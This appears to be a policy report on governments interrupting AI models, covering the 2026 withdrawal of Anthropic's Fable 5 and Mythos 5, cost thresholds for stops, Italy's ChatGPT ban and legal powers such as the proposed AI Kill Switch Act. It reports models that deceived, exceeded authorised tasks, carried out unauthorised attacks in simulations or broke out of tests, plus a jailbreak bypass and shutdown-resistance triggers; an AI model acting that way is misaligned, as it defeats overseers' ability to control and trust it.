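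The supply-chain equation shows roughly how much these conditions matter. Suppose a software team depended on Fable 5 for 20 percent of its output by that Friday, and Opus 4.8 could take over nine tenths of that work immediately. The team would lose 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, of its output. Suppose instead that a year later the team depends on Claude for 60 percent of its output, an order covers every Claude model, and the team's fallback can do only three tenths of the work. It would lose 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. These figures are invented, but the June withdrawal was much closer to the first case.

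The withdrawal produced a common-mode loss, since one order removed the same model from many products on the same evening. The loss also passed from Anthropic through GitHub to programmers who had no contract with Anthropic, which is a supply cascade with a single link. The notices do not show that the loss spread further. The episode also did not test whether displaced users would overload rival providers, because most of them had no need to leave Anthropic. The absence of reported disasters is therefore poor evidence that a regulator could stop a well-established model just as safely.

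Mythos 5 was harder to replace because security teams valued it for abilities that Anthropic had withheld from its public models. Without it, a defender may take two weeks longer to find a flaw, and an attacker may find it first. Glasswing members had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April, but it is unclear whether they could go back to it. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the ban. The letter is good evidence that people in the field expected harm, but it does not show how much occurred.

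### Who got the models back first

| Users | Model | Return |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 US companies and federal agencies approved by the Commerce Department | Mythos 5 | Approved on 26 June |
| Users of Anthropic's own platforms | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot users | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Fable 5 | "As quickly as possible" after Anthropic's own platforms |
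| Other Glasswing members, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees". Everyone had lost access because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, but it could check whether an organisation was on the list. If the first order had worked this way, the NSA might never have lost access.

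Fable 5 had stronger filters but was open to anyone, so its return had to wait for a better filter. Anthropic trained one that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Limiting capabilities in this way is one of the milder restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues recommend when evidence is weak. The government began with the harshest measure, and the milder one followed more than two weeks later. Anthropic says the new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

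It is unclear which other steps the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. Lutnick's letter mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" without elaborating. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, share serious jailbreaks with them quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

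The most useful proposal for future cases is a common scale for jailbreak severity, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. An official who trusted that score might have asked for a new filter and left the model running. But officials would have little reason to trust a score that the developer assigned alone.

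Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability may have weakened the government's position. But an official had predicted on the first night that the lockdown could end within weeks, and by 30 June Anthropic had also produced the new filter. The controls might therefore have ended when they did even if no other model had had similar capabilities.

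### Customers outside the United States

Axios reports that the withdrawal caused uncertainty among US allies and stunted their cyber capabilities, but it names no country and gives no example. The order gave allies no special treatment. A hospital in Milan, for example, needed a licence to use Fable 5, just as a company in a hostile state did. Anthropic says that the organisations approved on 26 June, when the order was first relaxed, were American, so the change did not help such a hospital.

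Large foreign companies are exposed in the same way. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, has agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks and hospitals. A similar order against an established Claude model would presumably cut off nearly all of those employees. An American firm might hope for a place on an approved list, but Tata would depend on a foreign government to include it. A place on the list also offers limited security, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

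A country that wants to avoid this could run a model whose weights are public. Nextgov reports that Chinese open-source models are beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of models from the major American developers. The US government can't switch off a copy that a foreign government agency runs itself, but the agency would also lose the protection of a recall.

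## Whether the cost of disruption deters regulators

Few customers had come to rely on Fable 5 when US officials stopped it. The decision might have been much harder if hospitals, banks and tax offices had been using the model for two years. The argument that regulators would then hesitate has four premises:

1. Many organisations cannot replace the model quickly.
2. A regulator cannot confine a stop to the hazard.
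3. Losses spread beyond the provider's direct customers.
4. People blame regulators for losses they can see, and regulators know less about those losses than the provider does.

The conclusion is that regulators will act late, too broadly or not at all.

The first three premises are mostly sound. A bank needs weeks or months to approve a new supplier, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and Cursor's customers lost service in September 2026 because Anthropic's models had failed. However, a customer who loses one version of a model can often use another from the same provider. Even without such exceptions, the premises would show only that stopping a model causes serious disruption. Whether that deters regulators depends on what they compare it with.

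### Comparing the hazard with the disruption

A regulator trying to keep total expected losses as low as possible would stop a model when

p × e × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model will cause a harm of size H if it stays in service, e is the share of that harm a stop would avert, and C is the cost of the disruption. Rearranging gives C / (e × H) as the lowest probability that justifies a stop.

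Suppose the hazard is a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion, and a stop would avert 80 percent of the expected harm. If the model is new and stopping it would cost $50 million, the regulator should act once the probability of an attack passes a threshold of about 0.6 percent, or one in 160. If the model is well established and stopping it would cost $900 million, the threshold is 11.25 percent, or about one in nine. A 5 percent chance of the attack would therefore justify stopping the new model but not the established one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why some reluctance is reasonable. The argument describes a failure of regulation only if regulators hold back even when the probability is above the threshold.

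The size of the harm matters as much as the disruption. For a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, the probability threshold for the established model would fall to 0.11 percent. Disruption is therefore a poor reason to tolerate a credible risk of catastrophe, although nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence. Disruption matters more for moderate hazards. The rule also measures deaths and late refunds in the same unit, which many officials would refuse to do.

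Part of the dispute over Fable 5 was about e, the share of harm that a stop would avert. Anthropic said that eight other models could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use one of them instead. If a stop averted only 10 percent of the harm, the threshold for the new model would rise from 0.6 percent to 5 percent.

Regulators can also choose how much of a model's use to stop. Suppose that removing the established model's internet access would avert 60 percent of the harm and cost $20 million, which is worthwhile if p is above 0.33 percent. Shutting the model down completely would avert another 20 percent of the harm but cost another $880 million, which is worthwhile only if p is above 44 percent. In this example, the high cost of a shutdown is a reason to choose the narrower measure rather than do nothing. If the hazard were present in every use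 of the model, the narrower measure might avert almost nothing, and the regulator would again have to choose between a shutdown and inaction.

### How waiting raises the cost

A model may become more dangerous long after release, for example because users find better ways to connect it to tools. O'Brien and colleagues warn that many downstream systems may have incorporated it by then. A regulator who waits for better evidence may therefore have to disrupt more systems to stop the model.

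Suppose the cost of disruption starts at $50 million and doubles every four months. The regulator puts the chance of the $10 billion attack at 1 percent, which is above the threshold, but commissions a year-long study before acting. The study raises the estimate to 4 percent. By then disruption would cost $400 million and the threshold has risen to 5 percent, so the rule no longer supports a stop, even though the estimated chance of an attack has quadrupled.

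Waiting can still be the better choice if it is likely to settle the question. Suppose a three-month investigation would establish for certain whether the attack was coming, while the cost of disruption rose to $100 million. Stopping the model immediately has an expected net benefit of

0.01 × $8 billion − $50 million = $30 million

Waiting, and stopping the model only if it proves dangerous, has an expected net benefit of

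0.01 × ($8 billion − $100 million) = $79 million

Waiting does better because it avoids the disruption altogether 99 times out of 100. But the calculation assumes that the attack won't happen during the investigation. If the model is dangerous and there is more than a 62 percent chance of the attack coming within those three months, the regulator should stop the model immediately. Delay is therefore easier to defend for a hazard that builds up slowly than for an attack method that is already circulating. A regulator could also stop the model only during the investigation, which would limit the disruption to a few weeks or months.

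### The advantage of being indispensable

Raising the cost of disruption from $50 million to $900 million raises the threshold for interrupting the model eighteenfold. A provider can therefore protect itself from regulators without making its model any safer. For example, it might give hospitals free access for a year, or sell agents whose records only its own models can read. Ordinary competition for customers has the same effect, even if the provider doesn't intend it. Banks considered too big to fail have a similar advantage.

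Being indispensable protects a provider most when the danger comes from a few users, and less when the harm grows with use. Suppose a model gives biased answers about loan applications. If twice as many banks adopt it, both the harm and the disruption from stopping it roughly double, so the threshold stays where it was. But someone using the model to design a pathogen is no more dangerous because a thousand hospitals also use it. Those hospitals increase the disruption from a stop without increasing H.

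### Blame and missing information

Fear of blame could plausibly deter regulators from interrupting a model, though there is little direct evidence on how blame affects AI regulators. A hospital that loses its booking system knows whom to complain about, but people who are spared an attack don't know that anyone protected them. Suppose an official is blamed for all of the disruption but gets credit for only a third of the harm averted. The official's threshold for acting is then three times as high, at about 1.9 percent for the new model and 34 percent for the established one.

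Fear of blame can also encourage regulators to interrupt a model. After an attack, people ask why nobody stopped the model sooner, and an official who allows a second attack may lose their job. Fear of blame is therefore likely to make regulators too slow to act before the first attack and too hasty after it.

Leaving the decision to developers doesn't solve this, because they also have reasons not to restrict their own models. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks, and add that a cautious company may fall behind a less cautious rival. A regulator could reduce the competitive risk by imposing the same restriction on every company whose model has the same fault.

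Regulators know less than providers about who uses a model, but providers' knowledge is also limited because they can't see which hospitals use it through vendors. Providers also have an obvious reason to exaggerate the losses from a stop. A regulator who is unsure of the cost can make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a regulator thinks the disruption is equally likely to cost $50 million or $900 million. The average is $475 million, which gives a risk threshold of 5.9 percent for stopping the model. The regulator will then wrongly leave a model with a 3 percent risk in service if the true cost is $50 million, or wrongly stop a model with an 8 percent risk if it is $900 million. The officials who cut off the National Security Agency along with everyone else in June 2026 had probably underestimated the disruption.

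### What Italy's ban on ChatGPT cost

The most careful measurement of what people lose when a government blocks a model comes from Italy. The country banned ChatGPT from the start of April 2023 until late that month, after OpenAI had responded to the privacy concerns behind the ban. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to study how the ban affected programmers. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change over the same days in nearby countries without a ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

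Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered. Discover's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* presented the result as a sign that the industry's productivity had come to depend on ChatGPT.

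The 50 percent fall applied only to releases, which are finished versions of software published for others to install. Users who listed an organisation on their profile had about a 2.4 percent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no statistically significant change in these users' other coding activity, or in any coding activity by users who listed no organisation. The estimate was also very imprecise, as the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 91 percent for the fall.

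The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect. About 23 percent of users produced something on an average day, and they estimated that the ban raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, give or take 1.5 points. The ban is therefore unlikely to have reduced the number of active users by more than about 4 percent.

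Italian users did become less likely to close an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and other tasks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, nearly a third of the 1.4 percent average. But users with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban. Projects also accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been distracting these users, or they may have been losing time to its mistakes. In an earlier experiment that the economists cite, 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

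Some Italians evaded the ban. Italian use of the anonymity network Tor jumped, as did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the effects of losing access. GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

The study suggests that the disruption did little harm to programmers who had been typing questions into a four-month-old chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of how an interruption would affect a payments operator whose software calls a model thousands of times a day. If the provider closed the endpoint for everyone, that operator couldn't use a virtual private network to get around the order.

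The two papers also show how misleading an early estimate can be. The first is dated 20 April 2023, when the ban was still in force, and an official who read it that week might have believed that the ban had halved programmers' output, if only for two days. A regulator deciding whether to continue an interruption will usually have to rely on early estimates like this.

### A record of incidents that nobody stopped

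If disruption often deters people from stopping AI systems, there should be many cases in which somebody could have stopped one but didn't. Perez looked for such cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether a stop had been possible. After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, he found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the remaining 1,213.

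| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something or somebody stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| The technology needed for a stop did not exist | 126 | 10% |

The 80 percent figure is a poor measure of deterrence. Reluctance to use an existing power can explain at most the 340 incidents (28 percent of the total) in which a stop was available. Perez classified what was missing and did not ask why people with a usable stop hadn't used it. Some may have feared disruption, while others may not have noticed the harm or may have been making money from the system. Many of those with a usable stop weren't regulators. Legislators may also have refused to create some of the missing powers because they feared disruption, but the incident reports can't show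 whether they did.

Most of the incidents involve harmful information, such as deepfakes, defamation and biased classification. Stopping these harms may cause little disruption. Taking down a deepfake, for example, doesn't interrupt a hospital's bookings. If people often fail to stop harms even when doing so would disrupt little, other reasons for inaction must be common. A better test would compare similar incidents in systems that many organisations depended on and systems that few did. Perez instead compared systems by how independently they acted. He found stops in 32 percent of incidents with agentic systems and 18 percent of those with non-agentic ones, but could not tell whether people were warier of agents or the agents were more dangerous.

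The 80 percent figure is higher because of how incidents enter the database and how a stop is defined. A stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported in the news, so it is less likely to be counted. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

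The breakdown by cause is less reliable than the total. In about 80 percent of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Their agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez resolved the disagreements using a procedure he had set in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in five, so both models sometimes made the same mistake.

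The number of legal gaps depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. Perez treated them as a problem of missing legal duties, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that difficulty would move many of the 506 incidents into the technical category. Under either classification, more incidents went unstopped because the legal or technical means were lacking than because nobody used them.

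### Regulators who stopped something expensive

Aviation is a harder test of the argument, because grounding an airliner strands passengers immediately and everyone knows who gave the order. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. Perez emphasises that the FAA acted before anyone had established the cause. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020, when it approved corrections that airlines had to make to every plane before flying it again.

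So a high and very visible cost did not prevent a quick stop, though it may have caused some delay. Regulators left the aircraft flying for more than four months after the first crash, and the FAA, which supervises Boeing, was the last of the main regulators to ground it. But they may have been waiting for evidence, and two days is not a long delay. By 13 March the FAA also risked being blamed for not acting, since it would have found it very hard to defend itself if an aircraft that China and Europe had already grounded had crashed in the United States.

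The FAA sometimes grounds aircraft before anyone has died. It grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents that killed nobody, and let airlines resume flights only once they had modified the batteries.

Grounding an aircraft is in some ways easier than stopping a model. The FAA already had the power to order a grounding, and airlines knew exactly which of their planes the order covered and could use other types on some routes. A regulator who closed a model's API endpoint might not learn which hospitals had lost service until the hospitals complained.

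The US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, despite the cost of disruption. Perez cites an estimate that the moratorium eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut deepwater permits by about 71 percent. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. This case supports the prediction that regulators act too broadly, but not that high costs stop them from acting.

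When a measure would be very disruptive, a regulator can also choose a milder one. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled more than two million Teslas because of problems with their Autosteer feature. Taking that many cars off the road would have caused enormous disruption. Instead, Tesla sent them a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed in use.

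The June 2026 order came about a day after Amazon's warning, but Fable 5 was only three days old, so the older cases are better evidence. They show that regulators sometimes stop something even when stopping it is expensive. They don't show how often disruption deters regulators, because officials who consider a stop and decide against it rarely say so publicly.

It is still plausible that the prospect of severe disruption at least makes regulators wait for stronger evidence or choose narrower measures. But a regulator who applied the decision rule correctly would do the same. To show that officials had been too reluctant, a researcher would need to know how likely and how severe they thought the harm was at the time, and how much disruption they expected a stop to cause. No study of AI regulators appears to have established this.

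### Intervening before release

A government can avoid much of the disruption by acting before anyone depends on a model. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, citing The Information, quotes a staff memo saying officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI made the model generally available about two weeks later.

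OpenAI complied, but said in a statement reproduced in Android Authority's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that the process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. These losses are real, but delaying a release does not break working software. If a two-week delay cost $10 million and averted the same 80 percent of the harm, it would be worth imposing if the chance of the $10 billion attack were more than 0.125 percent. The government also knew who the partners were, so it would have known whom a stop would affect.

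President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release. Perez dates it to a week before the Anthropic order, so the government was already moving towards earlier intervention. The timing therefore does not show that officials learnt from the disruption the Anthropic order caused.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about regulators because OpenAI made the decision itself. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped a planned October launch after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI is still working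 on the underlying model.

Meanwhile, the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed in service, although OpenAI had rated its cyber abilities as critical, the highest level on its scale. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI may have been more willing to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that customers were using. But the two models had different problems, and OpenAI may have thought the released model's safeguards were good enough, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

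Officials who intervene earlier know less about the danger, so they may delay many harmless models and still miss a dangerous one. A two-week limited release might well have caught the bypass that Amazon reported in Fable 5 two days after the launch. But it would not catch a danger that appears only after users have spent a year connecting the model to new tools.

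## Legal powers to interrupt a model, and what they say about downstream harm

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, although no law required it to agree. Perez notes that the executive order on AI signed that month only directs officials to design a voluntary scheme, which could give them up to 30 days' access to a new model before its wider release. The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence. A developer may be less willing to withdraw a model that customers are already paying for, so a government may need a law that lets it compel the company to do so.

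Some of the laws that could be used to interrupt a model were written for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or keeping military technology from hostile states. The table compares three laws in force with a bill before the US Congress.

| Power | Who can order what | Grounds | Review | Duty to consider dependent organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts | None stated |
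| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence to supply foreign persons | National security or foreign policy | Very limited | Only a general policy of considering the US economy |
| EU data-protection law | A national authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data | A breach of the data-protection rules | National courts | Only general guidance against excessive inconvenience |
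| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order steps up to a full shutdown | A defined incident has occurred | The department, then a federal appeals court | Only when writing general rules |

### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission has the clearest power over frontier models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to investigate providers, test their models, require corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

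Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses a request risks the fine. For a model behind an API, compliance would presumably mean closing the endpoint to customers in the EU.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal contains no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to request a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law generally requires a stronger justification for a harsher measure.

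The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider offers a way to reduce a systemic risk, such as disabling one capability, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The provider could use these talks to explain what its customers would lose, but the talks are optional and do not include the customers.

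Providers also have procedural rights. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the protections of an earlier EU product safety regulation, which normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, except in urgent cases. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), a set of procedural rules from July 2026, also provides a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding (evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation). The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, but its model could already be unavailable by then. A provider might object that procedural rules can't add an interim power that Article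 93 lacks.

The hospital's scheduling vendor builds its system on the model, so it may complain to the Commission that the model's provider is breaking the rules. The Commission must hear the vendor before closing a case it opened because of that complaint, but it has no such duty before withdrawing the model. The hospital, which only uses the vendor's product, has even less standing. It could ask the EU courts to annul the withdrawal decision only by showing that the decision concerned it directly and individually, a test that ordinary customers rarely meet.

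The Commission could still consider the hospital's losses when deciding whether a withdrawal is "appropriate", and a careful official probably would. But the article does not require anyone to find out which hospitals use the model.

### The stop button for high-risk systems

The AI Act separately requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, which serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first is on the list, but an appointment scheduler probably isn't. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Advisori's *Article 14 AI Act* says these requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

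The system's provider has to build the button, and the hospital's staff would press it. Perez notes that no public authority may press it. The hospital must also suspend use of the system if it finds a serious risk. Neither duty applies to the underlying model, which may be serving thousands of other products.

If the Commission withdrew the model that the emergency software relies on, the software would stop ranking patients without anyone pressing the button. Whether it stopped safely would depend on what the vendor had designed the button to do. If pressing it hands the queue to a nurse, the vendor could make the loss of the model trigger the same handover. Article 14 doesn't require this, although the Act's rules on robustness mention backup and fail-safe plans as ways to keep a high-risk system reliable.

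### Export controls as an off switch

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June 2026 order against Anthropic as the first known US use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. These controls normally require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, so an export order could restrict access for a French engineer in Seattle.

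It is disputed whether answering a request through an API is an export. The customer receives text, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2009 guidance, the Commerce Department treated supplying computing capacity over the internet as a service outside the export regulations, if the customer didn't receive controlled software or technology. On that view, letting a hospital in Milan use Fable 5 exports nothing unless the answers contain controlled information.

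The government has a better argument in the rules on military intelligence. These restrict services that Americans provide to the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, as well as goods and software. They also let the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of the risk. Lutnick reportedly relied partly on this risk. But the rules are about particular users, and the June order covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. The government would have to argue that the company had no narrower way to keep the dangerous users out reliably. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders can't check how the department made this argument. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the question wasn't resolved.

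The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives dependent organisations very little protection. It states a policy of using controls only after full consideration of their impact on the US economy. That could include the impact on American hospitals, but the policy gives them no right to be heard. The act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of US agencies. A company can still bring some claims, such as that an order violates the constitution, but these are harder to win.

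A customer may also violate an export order if its foreign employees can still reach the restricted model through its internal tools. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model, and to record when they cut access and what they used instead. Even switching to an unrestricted model may require a new review of data handling and promises to customers. The scheduling vendor could therefore face a week of legal work after losing its model.

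### When the government is the customer

A government can also stop its own agencies from using a model. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened defence contractors' use of Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

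The government took these measures using its powers as a buyer. They did not shut down any API endpoint, and a hospital with no federal contract could keep using Claude as before. The dispute was over the terms on which the government could use Claude, not a hazard that made the model unsafe for everyone.

The transition period still suggests that officials thought a large organisation might need six months to replace an established model. The June order gave customers no time. Fable 5's customers needed far less than six months, because the model was three days old and Anthropic's older models stayed in service. But the export-control process would not have guaranteed them more time even if they had been using it for two years.

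### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has no provisions specific to AI models. The GDPR allows a national authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Italian authority's president used this power on 30 March, in an urgent order that took effect immediately. He cited the lack of a clear legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model, inaccurate statements about real people, and the absence of an age check. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and faced a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

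The order restricted the processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI complied by closing ChatGPT to users there. Anthropic later complied with a rule about foreigners by closing two models to everyone. In both cases the company decided how to comply, and the shutdown was broader than the legal concern behind it.

In April the authority listed conditions for lifting the order, including clearer information for users and a way to object to the use of their data. OpenAI therefore knew what it had to fix, and it met enough of the conditions to return at the end of the month. Anthropic, by contrast, says officials had described the bypass only verbally when they ordered the withdrawal in June 2026.

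A recital to the GDPR advises authorities that their measures should avoid "excessive inconveniences for the persons concerned". This is the nearest the law comes to protecting people who depend on a service, and it is only guidance. The GDPR is also poorly suited to the most serious hazards, because a model could help someone design a pathogen without breaking any privacy rule.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

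The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the US government a power designed for interrupting AI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

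The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an API or similar service, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that operates a product incorporating the model can also qualify, so the bill might cover a host cloud such as AWS or a very large software vendor.

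The revenue test may leave a gap for new models. Fable 5 didn't exist in 2025, so it had no revenue that year. If the $500 million must come from the model itself, the bill couldn't have applied to Fable 5 before 2027. If revenue from a developer's earlier models counts, a large developer would be covered from the first day. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

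Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and few other proposals address so directly the possibility that others may rely on the model.

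However, the Secretary has to consider these things only when writing general rules, and doesn't have to act on them. The sponsors' announcement describes the bill as establishing a graduated framework, which is a stronger claim than the text supports. A separate clause requires emergency orders to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the damage an order would do. If a model used by 300 hospitals hid one of its actions from a monitoring program, the Secretary could choose a response to fit the concealment without considering what the hospitals would lose. A court might read the two clauses together, and the Secretary could order a move to backups, but the text doesn't require either.

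### What would trigger an emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
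- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

None of them counts if it happens during structured testing.

The two cases that the sponsors cite fit these definitions badly. Officials stopped Fable 5 because people might get round its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. No attack had killed anyone or caused $100 million in damage, and a model that obeys a malicious user isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could answer that the agents were no longer in a structured test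 once they had broken out of it, but the bill would still apply only if it covered unreleased models.

The bill therefore gives broad power to interrupt a model that misbehaves, but only narrow power to interrupt one that people misuse. A single concealed action by a model could justify an order even if it harmed nobody, while a credible warning of a catastrophic cyberattack might not. Under the decision rule in the previous section, an official would act even on a small probability of harm if the harm were large enough, but this bill would often make the official wait.

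### Notice, appeal and penalties

A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as practicable, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. This notice would help the scheduling vendor, but it would come after the order and reach the hospitals only if the vendor passed it on.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is refused if the Secretary doesn't answer. A company that used its full 48 hours could have its model off for a week before it got an answer. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company that received the order, so a hospital that uses the model would have to rely on the company to make its case.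 The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no test for when the model may return.

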